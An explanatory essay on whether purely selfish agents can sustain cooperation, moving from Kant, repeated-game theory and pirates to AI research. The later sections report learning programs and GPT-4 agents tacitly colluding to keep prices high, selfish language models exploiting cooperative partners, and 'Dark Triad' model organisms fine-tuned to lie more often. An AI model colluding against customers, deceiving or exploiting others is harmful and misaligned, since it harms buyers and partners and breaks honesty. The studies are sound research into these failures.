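Immanuel Kant thought that it could. Others had said that only a nation of angels could keep up a republic, because people are too selfish. Kant replied in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, that the problem of organizing a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". All his devils need laws to survive, but each secretly wants to be exempt from them. A good constitution would set their selfish aims against each other, so that they behaved in public as if they had no such aims.

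A society of purely selfish agents is a harder test of self-interest than the cases in earlier sections, where selfish agents could profit from other people's better motives. Reuben and Suetens's selfish players, for example, had reason to cooperate because a few of their partners would probably have returned cooperation even in the last round, whereas none of Kant's devils would.

Kant was sure that the problem had a solution, but he did not describe one. A state needs police and judges, who in this state would be devils too. He had raised this difficulty in *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), where he wrote that man is an animal who needs a master, that the master is also an animal who needs a master, and that a perfect solution is impossible.

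### Strangers who cannot recognize each other

Bill and Rose could deter each other from cheating because they kept meeting. But in a large society, a cheat can move on to somebody new. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori asked whether a community could still deter cheats even if its members could not recognize each other.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) describes a model in which players are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Players see only what happens in their own games. Everyone follows a "contagion strategy", cooperating until they see a defection and defecting against everyone from then on. If one player cheats, his partner starts defecting, which makes her next partner defect too. Defection spreads this way, and eventually the cheat's own partners defect against him.

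With only two players, this is the same as grim. In a large community, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so the collapse takes about ten rounds to spread through 1,000 people and about twenty to spread through a million. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player needs the following patience to stay honest:

| People in the community | Lowest δ at which cheating does not pay |
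|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | about 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.97 |

Wolitzky doubts that a whole city of anonymous, selfish agents could cooperate, even though people who trade with a stranger every day seem patient enough to do so, since their δ from one day to the next is probably above 0.97. There are two main reasons to agree with him.

One problem is that victims of cheating may not want to start defecting themselves. If Rose is patient and is the first to meet a cheat, she may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. Kandori proved that she would defect if she lost enough by cooperating with a defector. But Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that this loss has to become implausibly large as the community grows.

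In 1994, Glenn Ellison found a remedy in occasional amnesties. After each round, a random public signal may prompt everyone to start cooperating again. The chance of an amnesty is just high enough that a player neither gains nor loses by starting a collapse. Once a collapse has begun, one more defector does less extra damage, so a victim now gains by defecting too.

The other reason is that some people will defect whatever happens. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that Kandori's model excludes mistakes. In Ellison's version, cooperation can survive mistakes if they are rare enough, but not a small share of people who always defect. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that in any large anonymous community where each member has even a small chance of being such a person, nearly everyone defects, however patient they are.

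The proof relies on nobody knowing exactly how many constant defectors there are. If there might be 50 or 51, a selfish person who behaves like one of them hardly changes what anyone else does. He gains from every defection and loses almost nothing later, and the same is true of every other selfish person. Kant required his devils to be intelligent, and this kind of order would need all of them to be, because a few impulsive ones would ruin it.

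### What a record has to contain

Communities do much better if members can find out about each other's past. Kandori also shows in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that they can then sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes according to fixed rules.

In a simple example from Wolitzky, a player has a good record if both sides cooperated or both defected in each of their past interactions. Players with good records cooperate with each other and defect on anyone with a bad record, so a player who cheats faces defection from everyone for the rest of their life. With the usual payoffs, this deters a selfish player whose δ is at least 0.5, regardless of the community's size.

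The system fails if the record shows only what its owner did. Rose gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator (5 instead of 3), so a defection on her record must make her lose at least 2 points in later dealings. But the community also needs her to defect on known cheats, which gains her only 1 point (1 instead of 0). If she loses 2 points for any defection, she will cooperate with cheats too, and they will go unpunished.

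One remedy is to also record what the other person did, so that people can tell punishing a cheat from cheating. Another is to let people refuse to deal. Nobody is tempted to refuse an honest partner, so a refusal does not need an explanation.

Records also depend on somebody reporting honestly. Wolitzky describes how eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 often gave bad ratings to buyers who had rated them badly. In 2008, eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings. Buyers no longer had to fear retaliation, but a purely selfish buyer still has no reason to take a minute to rate a seller she will never use again. Cheats can also return under a new name, so newcomers may have to accept poor terms until they build up a record.

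Some evidence suggests that fear for one's reputation matters outside markets too. In an experiment in Kampala that Wolitzky describes, people were much more generous to members of their own ethnic group than to others, but only when the recipient could see who was giving. The researchers concluded that people favored their own group because they feared punishment from it, not because they cared about it more.

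A study of schools in rural Kenya found something similar. In ethnically mixed areas, school committees put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and the schools had less money. Sanctions seem to have worked within ethnic groups but not between them. But people in both places also had ordinary human motives, including shame, which makes a bad reputation unpleasant even for someone who loses no business by it.

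### Why enforcement weakens as groups grow

Group size matters mainly because people in large groups usually see only part of what happens, or only the combined result of everyone's actions.

Suppose farms share a river and can measure only its total pollution. They agree to punish everyone if the total exceeds a limit. Each farm's emissions vary a little by chance, so nobody can be sure whether one farm's cheating will push the total over the limit. According to results that Wolitzky surveys, the chance that it will is at most roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the number of farms. With 10,000 farms instead of 100, the chance is ten times smaller, so the punishment would have to be ten times worse to have the same effect. It would also fall on honest farmers whenever bad luck pushed the total over the limit.

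Watching individuals is more effective, but it takes time. Someone who deals with one person a day could deal with everyone in a village of 200 in less than a year, but would need more than 270 years in a city of 100,000. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed in 2021 that cooperation can break down in a large population even if people recognize each other. If some people always defect and each pair meets too rarely, nobody learns enough about the others soon enough to reward or punish them.

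Gossip can solve this problem, because people may discuss dozens of others in a single conversation. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, gossip makes cooperation possible again under quite mild conditions. Real gossip among selfish people might be less useful, since a merchant could gain by slandering a competitor.

### Who pays for punishment?

Refusing to deal with a cheat is easy and often saves money. But catching a thief or testifying against a violent neighbour can be expensive or dangerous, and everybody benefits no matter who does it, so each selfish agent would rather leave it to someone else. The thief can foresee this, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter him.

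Many people will pay to punish those who don't cooperate. Fehr and Gächter (1999) found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that players punished those who contributed little to a common fund, even when punishing was costly and brought no material benefit. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them.

Their best-known experiment, from 2002, ruled out most selfish reasons for doing this. In it, 240 students played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 units of money and could put some of it into a group project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. In some rounds, players could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. No two players met more than once, so a punisher could not benefit if the other person behaved better afterwards.

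Even so, 84% of players punished somebody at least once. In the last round with punishment, 39% of players contributed everything they had, while 59% contributed nothing in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter thought the punishers acted mostly out of anger at people who took advantage of the group.

The punishers may have been following an everyday habit of defending themselves against people they would meet again, or they may have wanted to teach cheats a lesson for the benefit of the next group. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tested these ideas by hiding all punishments until the end of the session, so that they could not change anyone's behavior during it. Players still punished. They also still contributed, apparently because they expected to be punished if they did not. This suggests that many people simply want to punish cheats. A society of purely selfish agents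 could not rely on that desire.

Selfish agents could instead reward someone for punishing criminals. Wolitzky describes a model he built with Daron Acemoglu, in which a selfish enforcer can punish citizens at some loss to himself. The citizens choose how much to contribute to everyone, including him. They do better to stop contributing only when he fails to punish a crime. He then punishes criminals to keep receiving contributions, and the citizens obey to avoid punishment. If they all stopped contributing after any crime, he would get nothing whether or not he punished the criminal, so he would have no reason to punish. If his punishments are effective enough, the citizens can go on cooperating normally after a crime.

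So the citizens can be the master that Kant's master needs. But in this model everyone sees every contribution and every punishment, and bribes are usually secret. Suppose a judge's post is worth 200,000 euros more to her than her next best job, and there is a 5% chance that a bribe is discovered. If losing her post is the only penalty, a selfish judge expects to gain from any bribe above 10,000 euros. An inspector could make discovery more likely, but somebody would have to stop him from taking bribes too.

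Even a minority of honest officials makes bribery harder. A criminal who cannot tell which judges are honest risks being reported whenever he offers a bribe. If all judges are selfish, one may still report him for a reward, but he can often prevent this by offering more than the reward.

### Does self-interest explain real societies?

The economist Ken Binmore argued in *Natural Justice* (2005) that a lasting social contract has to be an equilibrium, in which it is in each person's interest to keep to the contract if others do. Officials and citizens enforce it by keeping each other in check, without an outside power. The folk theorem implies that many such contracts are possible, and Binmore thinks that we evolved a sense of fairness to choose among them.

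Herbert Gintis disagreed with Binmore in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*. He argued that when a game has several players, the folk theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability, which means roughly that people would not return to them after a disturbance. He also thought Binmore was wrong about human nature, and that we evolved to be "strong reciprocators", who cooperate with cooperators and punish cheats even at a loss to themselves.

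Samuel Bowles and Gintis also asked how large numbers of people would come to follow the same equilibrium. They called this the "missing choreographer" problem. Wolitzky agrees that the problem may be worse in larger groups, but says he knows of no research on whether it is for repeated games.

Costly punishment may be less important in everyday life than in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. Wolitzky cites Nicolas Baumard and Francesco Guala, who suggest that people mostly deal with cheats by avoiding them. If they are right, selfish agents could often deal with cheats the same way, because avoiding a cheat is usually in one's own interest.

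Kölle and colleagues' experiment is about the closest thing to a laboratory test of this dispute. Even when the future mattered enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation, all-selfish groups cooperated less than half as often as prosocial groups. This supports Bowles and Gintis's point that an equilibrium can exist without people reaching it. But the groups had no records, courts or police, and only twenty games in which to learn. Binmore could fairly reply that real societies have had centuries to find equilibria that work.

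### Pirates and prison gangs

Some groups have kept order when they could rely on neither the law nor each other's good character. Peter Leeson studied pirates of the early eighteenth century in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007). Crews averaged about 80 men who, as criminals, could hardly take a dispute to court. Before a voyage, they agreed on written articles that fixed each man's share of the loot and the penalties for breaking the rules. Under the articles of Bartholomew Roberts's crew, anyone who cheated the company of even a dollar's worth could be left on a deserted shore.

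Pirates also had to protect themselves from their own leaders. They elected their captain and gave him full command only in a chase or a battle. A separately elected quartermaster handed out food, loot and punishments. Crews could vote a captain out, as Charles Vane's did in 1718 after he refused to attack a French warship. This division of power is close to what Kant had in mind, since the ambitions of the captain and the quartermaster kept each other in check.

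Conditions on the ship made it unusually easy for selfish men to cooperate. They lived close together, so theft was hard to hide, and every man lost part of his share when somebody stole from the common loot. The captain usually got only about twice an ordinary share, so the men had less reason to fight over the post. Even the generous payments for lost limbs made sense for selfish men, who might lose a limb themselves.

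But pirates seem to have cared about more than profit. When they captured a merchant ship, they often asked the sailors how their captain had treated them, and punished him if he had been cruel. Leeson thinks greed explains most of what pirates did, and a reputation for punishing cruel captains may have helped with recruitment. The historian Marcus Rediker sees more solidarity in these punishments, because many pirates had suffered under such captains. The best-documented crews sailed only from around 1716 to 1726, so we can't tell from them whether this kind of order could last for generations.

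David Skarbek studied California's prisons in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014). Prisoners there trade drugs and other forbidden goods, but cannot ask a guard to collect a debt. Until about the 1950s, they relied on an informal "convict code", under which a man who informed on others or failed to pay his debts lost his reputation. As the prisons filled with younger men who did not know each other, the code stopped working and gangs replaced it.

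A gang takes responsibility for what its members do. If a member doesn't pay a debt to someone in another gang, his own gang may pay it, make him work it off or beat him. A lender therefore needs to know only which gang a man belongs to, much as a stranger in Kandori's model needs to see only a label. The gang has a selfish reason to discipline its members, because it would lose business if others stopped trusting them. Skarbek adds that California's women's prisons, which held far fewer people, continued to rely on personal reputation and did not develop similar gangs. This fits the theory that reputation works best in small groups.

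Gang members are not Kant's devils either. They often come from the same neighbourhoods and have friends or relatives in the gang, and some are loyal enough to sacrifice a great deal for it. Many of the Greek prisoners whom Balafoutas and colleagues studied cooperated even in a one-shot game. Prison gangs also depend on a state that feeds their members and limits the violence.

Pirates and gangs kept order among themselves partly so they could rob or threaten others. Selfish agents who cooperate may do the same, so the order they create is not necessarily good for outsiders.

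### Adding more psychopathic members to a group

If prosocial motives help hold groups together, groups with more callous members should cooperate less. In *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019) tested this by varying the make-up of groups. They placed 190 students in rings of 5 to 11, so that each had two neighbours. In each of 50 rounds, a student could spend 20 points to give each neighbour 60, or do nothing.

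Each player earned 100 points a round if everyone cooperated and nothing if nobody did. Defecting saved a player only 20 points, so it was a mistake whenever it led even one neighbour to withhold 60 points in return. A selfish player who thought ahead therefore had good reason to cooperate if the neighbours were likely to retaliate.

The researchers counted the top quarter of scorers on a short version of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory as "high". Their statistical model implies the following rates for a typical player:

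| Share of high scorers in the group | Number of groups | Chance that a typical player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 70% |
| About 20% | 6 | 62% |
| About half | 8 | 49% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. It remained after the researchers adjusted for each player's own scores, which suggests that low scorers also cooperated less in mixed groups. This is plausible because a defector gives the neighbours a reason to defect, and their defection may then lead players further around the ring to do the same.

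The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. There were only 23 groups, and the analysis allowed for differences between individuals but not between groups, even though players in the same ring influence each other. Coldheartedness, the trait closest to a lack of prosocial motives, had almost no relation to cooperation (a correlation of 0.05), and fearless dominance had a weak negative one (−0.16). The students also scored far below people in two earlier studies, so a "high" scorer here may have been ordinary. The experiment suggests that the mix of personalities affects a group, but we can learn little from it about groups in which nobody cares about anyone else.

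### Do norms survive if hardly anyone cares about them?

In December 2024, Matthew Barnett and Steven Byrnes began debating this question as it applies to AI. In the online essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett proposed giving AI agents whose goals differ from ours some legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. He argued that most such agents would then gain more by trading with people than by stealing from them. Byrnes objected in the comments that this argument relied too much on experience with humans.

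Barnett thinks people rarely plan to deceive or harm others mainly because it seldom works. Societies have developed institutions that make antisocial behaviour unprofitable. When cheating works, it spreads, as it did when students found that ChatGPT could write their homework. Schools will then change their rules, for example by having students write under supervision, until cheating no longer works.

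Barnett accepts that humans have some inborn motives, but thinks our social behaviour comes mostly from cultural evolution. For example, people adopted contracts and property rights because they were useful, and only later came to feel that they ought to respect them. He therefore expects rational AI agents that face similar problems to adopt similar habits, except those that value stealing for its own sake.

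Byrnes replied that most people don't weigh the pros and cons of theft, because it never occurs to them to steal. If they spent months looking for safe ways to cheat, he thinks they would find some. He believes nearly everyone has an innate wish to do what the people they respect would approve of, and that this keeps norms stable. He estimates that about 1% of people are "sociopaths" who don't care about norms in themselves. He thinks the other 99% will shame and punish them, even when doing so leaves the punishers somewhat worse off.

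Byrnes argues that this would no longer work if 99% of the population were sociopaths. We can usually trust police officers, judges, soldiers and tax inspectors because most of them care about doing their jobs properly. In a society without such people, everyone would have to think constantly about who had access to weapons and money. He thinks we should then speak only of rules backed by force, not of norms. Those rules would have to hold against the enforcers too, and against coalitions that could gain by overturning them.

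Another commenter pointed out that companies and states are also fairly ruthless, yet institutions often restrain them. Byrnes answered that humans still make the decisions in these organizations, and that humans want to live on a healthy planet. Companies also lobby to change the rules they are supposed to follow.

Byrnes agrees with Barnett that two ruthless agents may cooperate if the incentives are right, or if somebody powerful is watching them. Their main disagreement here is over whether selfish agents could build and maintain the institutions that create those incentives. Barnett's example of schools does not settle this, because many of the teachers and officials who change the rules presumably care whether students learn.

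The Bavarian church tax supports each of them in part, since most members didn't pay when the tax wasn't enforced, but some did. Byrnes's figure of 1% is too low if it means people who usually act selfishly, since their share in Fehr and Charness's broad samples was at least 5%. Societies can evidently cope with more selfish people than he suggests.

But adding selfish people may not have a gradual effect. *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* argues that social order depends partly on norms that people have internalized and partly on how others behave. Many people cooperate only if others do, like many of those who waited at the traffic light in Gächter and colleagues' experiment. So if fewer people cared about a rule, some of those who did care might also stop following it.

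The number of caring people a society needs depends on how many people see each offence. Suppose a thief gains 100 euros but loses 500 if anybody reports him, and only people who care about the rule will report him. Stealing stops being profitable once the chance of a report reaches 20%. With one witness, 20% of the population has to care, but with ten, just over 2% is enough. In Byrnes's imagined society, where only 1% care, ten witnesses would give a 9.6% chance of a report, and the thief would gain by stealing. A hundred witnesses would raise the chance to 63%, but the report would still have to reach an official willing to act on it, and 99% of the officials would be selfish too.

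## Do artificial agents cooperate when only their own payoff counts?

Psychologists can only estimate how little a callous person cares about others, but researchers can decide in advance how much others' payoffs count in a learning program's training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to repeat the actions that earned the most. If the reward is only the program's own points, nothing in its training favours kindness or respect for rules.

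Such programs are therefore the clearest test of whether cooperation can come from self-interest alone. They test foresight less well, because a simple program learns by trial and error rather than working out the consequences of an action before taking it. It may never try the behaviour that would have earned the most.

### How two learners end up defecting

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had pairs of programs learn to play an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player lost 1 point a round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 3. By the formula for grim, selfish players can sustain cooperation in this game if δ is at least 0.5, and δ was 0.96.

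Each program consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. A "naive learner" keeps adjusting these probabilities in whichever direction raises its own expected total, on the assumption that the other program will stay as it is. Two naive learners tend to go wrong like this:

1. At first, both play more or less at random, so neither one's next move depends much on what the other has just done.
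2. Against such a partner, defecting saves 1 point a round and has almost no later cost. Both learn to defect more often.
3. Each now faces a partner who mostly defects, but defecting still saves 1 point, because it means losing 2 instead of 3.
4. Either program could learn to return cooperation. But its partner now hardly ever cooperates, so this would barely change its score, and it has little to learn from.
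5. Both settle on constant defection.

Over 50 runs, the naive learners lost an average of 1.98 points a round, almost exactly as much as agents that always defect. Patience did not help them, because neither learner ever met a partner whose cooperation depended on whether the learner cooperated.

### Learners that influence each other

Foerster and colleagues then built a learner that accounts for the other program's learning. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two programs' probabilities, and V₁ for the first program's expected total. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The new learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the other program is about to make to improve its own score. Because this change depends partly on θ₁, the first program can gain by returning cooperation and punishing defection, which makes cooperation more profitable for the other program.

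Pairs of these learners mostly arrived at tit-for-tat and lost only 1.06 points a round. They were just as selfish as the naive learners, and a selfish agent would have reason to switch to the new method. The table shows what a program scores per round with each method:

| Program's own method | Partner is a naive learner | Partner takes account of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
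| Takes account of the other's learning | −1.28 | −1.04 |

The new method scores better against either partner. These programs gain without any change in their objective, whereas Gauthier hoped to show that a selfish agent would gain by becoming a constrained maximizer.

However, the new learners could read each other's probabilities exactly, which makes them more transparent than people. In a harder game, a red program and a blue program collected red and blue coins, and taking a coin of the other's colour hurt the other program. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins the new learners took were their own colour when they could inspect each other, but only about 60% when they had to infer the other's strategy from its moves.

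Later researchers obtained cooperation without this kind of access. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained programs that could remember all the earlier rounds of a 100-round game. Each program played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which it was facing. The programs learned to cooperate with each other, and Weis and colleagues traced the process in stages:

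1. A program that meets many different strategies learns to work out which one it is facing and to adapt during the game.
2. This makes it open to extortion. A second program, trained only against a frozen copy of the first, learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and they ended up cooperating.

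Unlike Press and Dyson's extortioners, which get stuck in mutual defection when they meet, these adapted to each other. The programs also needed a variety of opponents to learn to cooperate. Those that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did those that were told whom they were playing. However, every game lasted exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues chose programs too small to exploit this, but a more capable learner might discover that defecting in round 100 can't be punished.

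The same problem can arise with language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from human writing and often cooperate before any further training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several of them on their own reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all of them cooperated to some extent at first but drifted into defection.

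In another of their games, two players repeatedly divide coins that are usually worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. The players can exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. Models trained on their own reward were truthful about how much they valued the coins but then claimed all of them, and each earned 27.5 points a round. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 each. When a selfish model played one of these cooperators, it earned 50.6 and the cooperator earned 17.5. Compared with two cooperators playing each other, the selfish model earned 0.7 points more and its partner earned 32.4 fewer. A model that gives no weight to its partner's loss has no reason to pass up even that small gain.

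Piche and colleagues had more success with a method that favours helping the partner after rounds in which the model did better than expected, and hurting the partner after worse ones. Two models trained this way averaged 41.6 points each, and selfish opponents could exploit them only slightly. A new selfish learner trained against one of them learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned more. However, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The method also needs information about the partner's rewards during training, which a real competitor would be unlikely to provide.

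### Programs that keep prices high

Competing sellers face a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they set prices. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

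Each program kept a table with an estimate of how much each price would earn in the long run, given the prices in the previous period. After every period it updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ was 0.95. Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0%, what firms would earn if they competed in a single period, to 100%, what a monopoly that owned all the firms would earn. With two firms, the programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how they learned. In one representative setting, they reached 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

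To test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn that undercutting pays, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and prices usually recovered after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first earned less overall than if it had not. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain shrank to 16%, not much more than the limited choice of prices would produce by itself. The programs kept prices high mainly when future profits mattered, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

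Like naive learners, these programs did not account for each other's learning, so failing to do so does not always lead to defection. One likely reason is that they experimented at random for a very long time, which gave them many chances to learn what follows a price cut. In one typical setting, their behavior took 850,000 periods to stabilize.

This cooperation harms customers. If each item costs 1 euro to make, competing firms would charge about 1.47 euros, while programs that settled on the same steady price most often chose 1.78. According to the model's demand formula, this increase brings the two firms about 20 euros more profit per period for every 100 potential customers. It leaves those customers about 27 euros worse off, counting both the higher price and the purchases they no longer make. Each firm has a selfish reason to consider the other, because the other could start a price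 war, but customers can only respond by buying less.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in much the same market. The agents were instructed to maximize their own firm's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Within 300 periods, they were charging more than competing firms would. Pairs whose instructions only repeated the importance of profit together earned close to what a monopoly would. Agents charged less when they were also reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

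Fear of retaliation seems to be part of the explanation. In each period the agents wrote down plans for the next one, and some planned to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, so either this fear isn't the whole explanation or the agents rarely spelled it out. In February 2026, the researchers found the same overall pattern with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4.

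### Do language models reason their way into defecting?

A language model has no obvious payoff of its own. Its developers train it to predict human writing and then to give answers that people find helpful, so it may cooperate because people do, or because cooperation sounds like the right answer. Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer. If careful thought supports acting selfishly in a prisoner's dilemma, this reasoning might make them less cooperative.

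Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with five pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model that reasons first and a similar one that does not. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. In their public goods game, four players could each put 100 points into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. Each model made each choice 100 times:

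| Models (without / with reasoning) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 100% / 0% | 64% / 0% |

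Cooperation fell in every pair, though only slightly for Claude. The models in each pair may also differ in other ways, but Li and Shirado got a similar result by changing only the instructions. GPT-4o contributed to the pool 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it had to reason in 15 steps first. The effect on punishment was less consistent. The reasoning model o1 was much less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish someone who had harmed a third party (59% versus 98%), but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude were slightly more willing.

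In a game played only once, a selfish player does best by defecting. A player who puts 100 points into the pool gets back 50 of them whatever the others do, and so loses 50. Li and Shirado treat the drop in cooperation as a lack of social intelligence, but if the aim is to earn points, o1 gave the better answer.

The case is less clear because the models did not know whether they were playing only once. The researchers did not tell them, since knowing that a round is the last encourages defection. If the same four players were to meet again and would all stop contributing after one defection, a selfish player should contribute whenever δ is at least one third. The reasoning models therefore had some reason to consider the future, but no information about how likely another round was or whether the others would retaliate.

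Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to count how much more a group earned than if its members had kept all their points, and the most it could gain was 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less.

The low earnings of the o1 groups do not show that any member made a mistake, because a member does not gain by contributing if the other three will not respond. Li and Shirado also told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain", not that the game would continue, so the experiment is weak evidence of how o1 would play if it knew it would be with the same group for a long time.

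### Repeated games with models from 2026

Companies have since replaced all the models in that study. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, many of them newer, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The instructions said that there would be exactly ten rounds with the same player. Three of the models illustrate how differently they behaved:

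| Model | Cooperation in most rounds | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 100% at first, then declining | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% at first, and above 54% until round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to strategic cooperation. As Affonso notes, it plays like the selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who imitates a reciprocator until there is nothing more to gain by it. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating in all ten rounds and 14 for defecting in all ten. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection follows from backward induction when players know each other to be selfish, but it earns few points against a partner who reciprocates.

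Claude Opus 4.6 was not playing for points alone. It cooperated only 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Since some opponents defected a lot, it presumably cooperated in the last round with well over 57% of those who had treated it well, giving up 2 points each time. Affonso suggests that training has made cooperation a goal in itself for such models, but he allows that they may simply not apply backward induction to these choices.

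The figures for individual models are rough because the largest models played each game only once against each opponent, and only against fixed strategies, while smaller models such as GPT-5 Nano also played each other. The wording of the game may matter even more. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but only 8% of the time in Affonso's games. Li and Shirado described cooperating as giving points to a partner, whereas Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters and listed their payoffs. If a change like this can almost reverse a model's behaviour, it is hard to say that the model has a stable level of selfishness.

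Newer models don't consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. Cooperation rose from 8% to 57% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Reasoning ability improved in both companies' models over this period, so it can't be the only cause of these changes, and it doesn't always lead to defection.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) confirms this with three more reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. They cooperated 91% of the time with partners who played a generous strategy and 18% with those who played an extortionate one. They cooperated 62% of the time when the partner had a good reputation and 42% when it had a bad one.

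It can be good selfish play to return a generous partner's cooperation, but not to refuse to cooperate with an extortioner who will never change. The models may have refused because they were holding out for better terms, copying a human dislike of unfair deals, or just answering defection with defection.

It would be a better sign of strategic cooperation if a model cooperated more with a partner it would meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in five openly available models: Falcon, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi. People cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, but the models as a group cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated most of the time even when their partners kept changing. Their cooperation evidently did not depend on the prospect of later rewards, so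 it is weak evidence of how a selfish agent would act.

### Models with dark personality traits

Researchers have also tried to make language models resemble callous people. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism in 318 people, then tried to produce the same traits in seven models. They retrained each model on the answers an extreme scorer would give to personality questionnaires. Training on as few as 36 questions changed how a model behaved in other tasks.

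In one of these tasks, the model had three chances to earn more by telling a lie that left someone else with less. Ordinary models lied 1.03 times on average, models trained on the psychopathy questionnaire 1.53 times, and those trained on all three traits 1.44 times. Among human participants, lying helped predict narcissism but not psychopathy, which was mainly associated with low empathy.

The person who heard the lie could not respond, so lying was always the best choice for a selfish agent. Lulla and colleagues did not have the models play a game in which honesty or cooperation could be rewarded later. Such a game could show whether a model that has learned to answer like a psychopath still cooperates when δ is high, and whether it stops in the last round.

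## Does cooperation still pay for a much stronger agent?

A selfish agent usually has reason to cooperate because others could make it worse off if it didn't. Bill could stop swapping caps with Rose, a pirate crew could vote out its captain, and a shop owner could dismiss an assistant who stole from the till. These threats would do little to deter someone strong enough to take the caps, the ship or the shop.

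Hobbes thought no human being was ever so strong that nobody could hurt them. In Part I of *Leviathan*, he argues that people are nearly equal in power because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plot or by joining with others. His answer to the Foole depends on this, since someone whom nobody could hurt would not need allies to survive. In Part II, he argues that a being with irresistible power would have ruled everyone, with no reason to make an agreement with them first. Hobbes is explaining God's right to rule, but the reasoning applies to any agent that nobody can resist.

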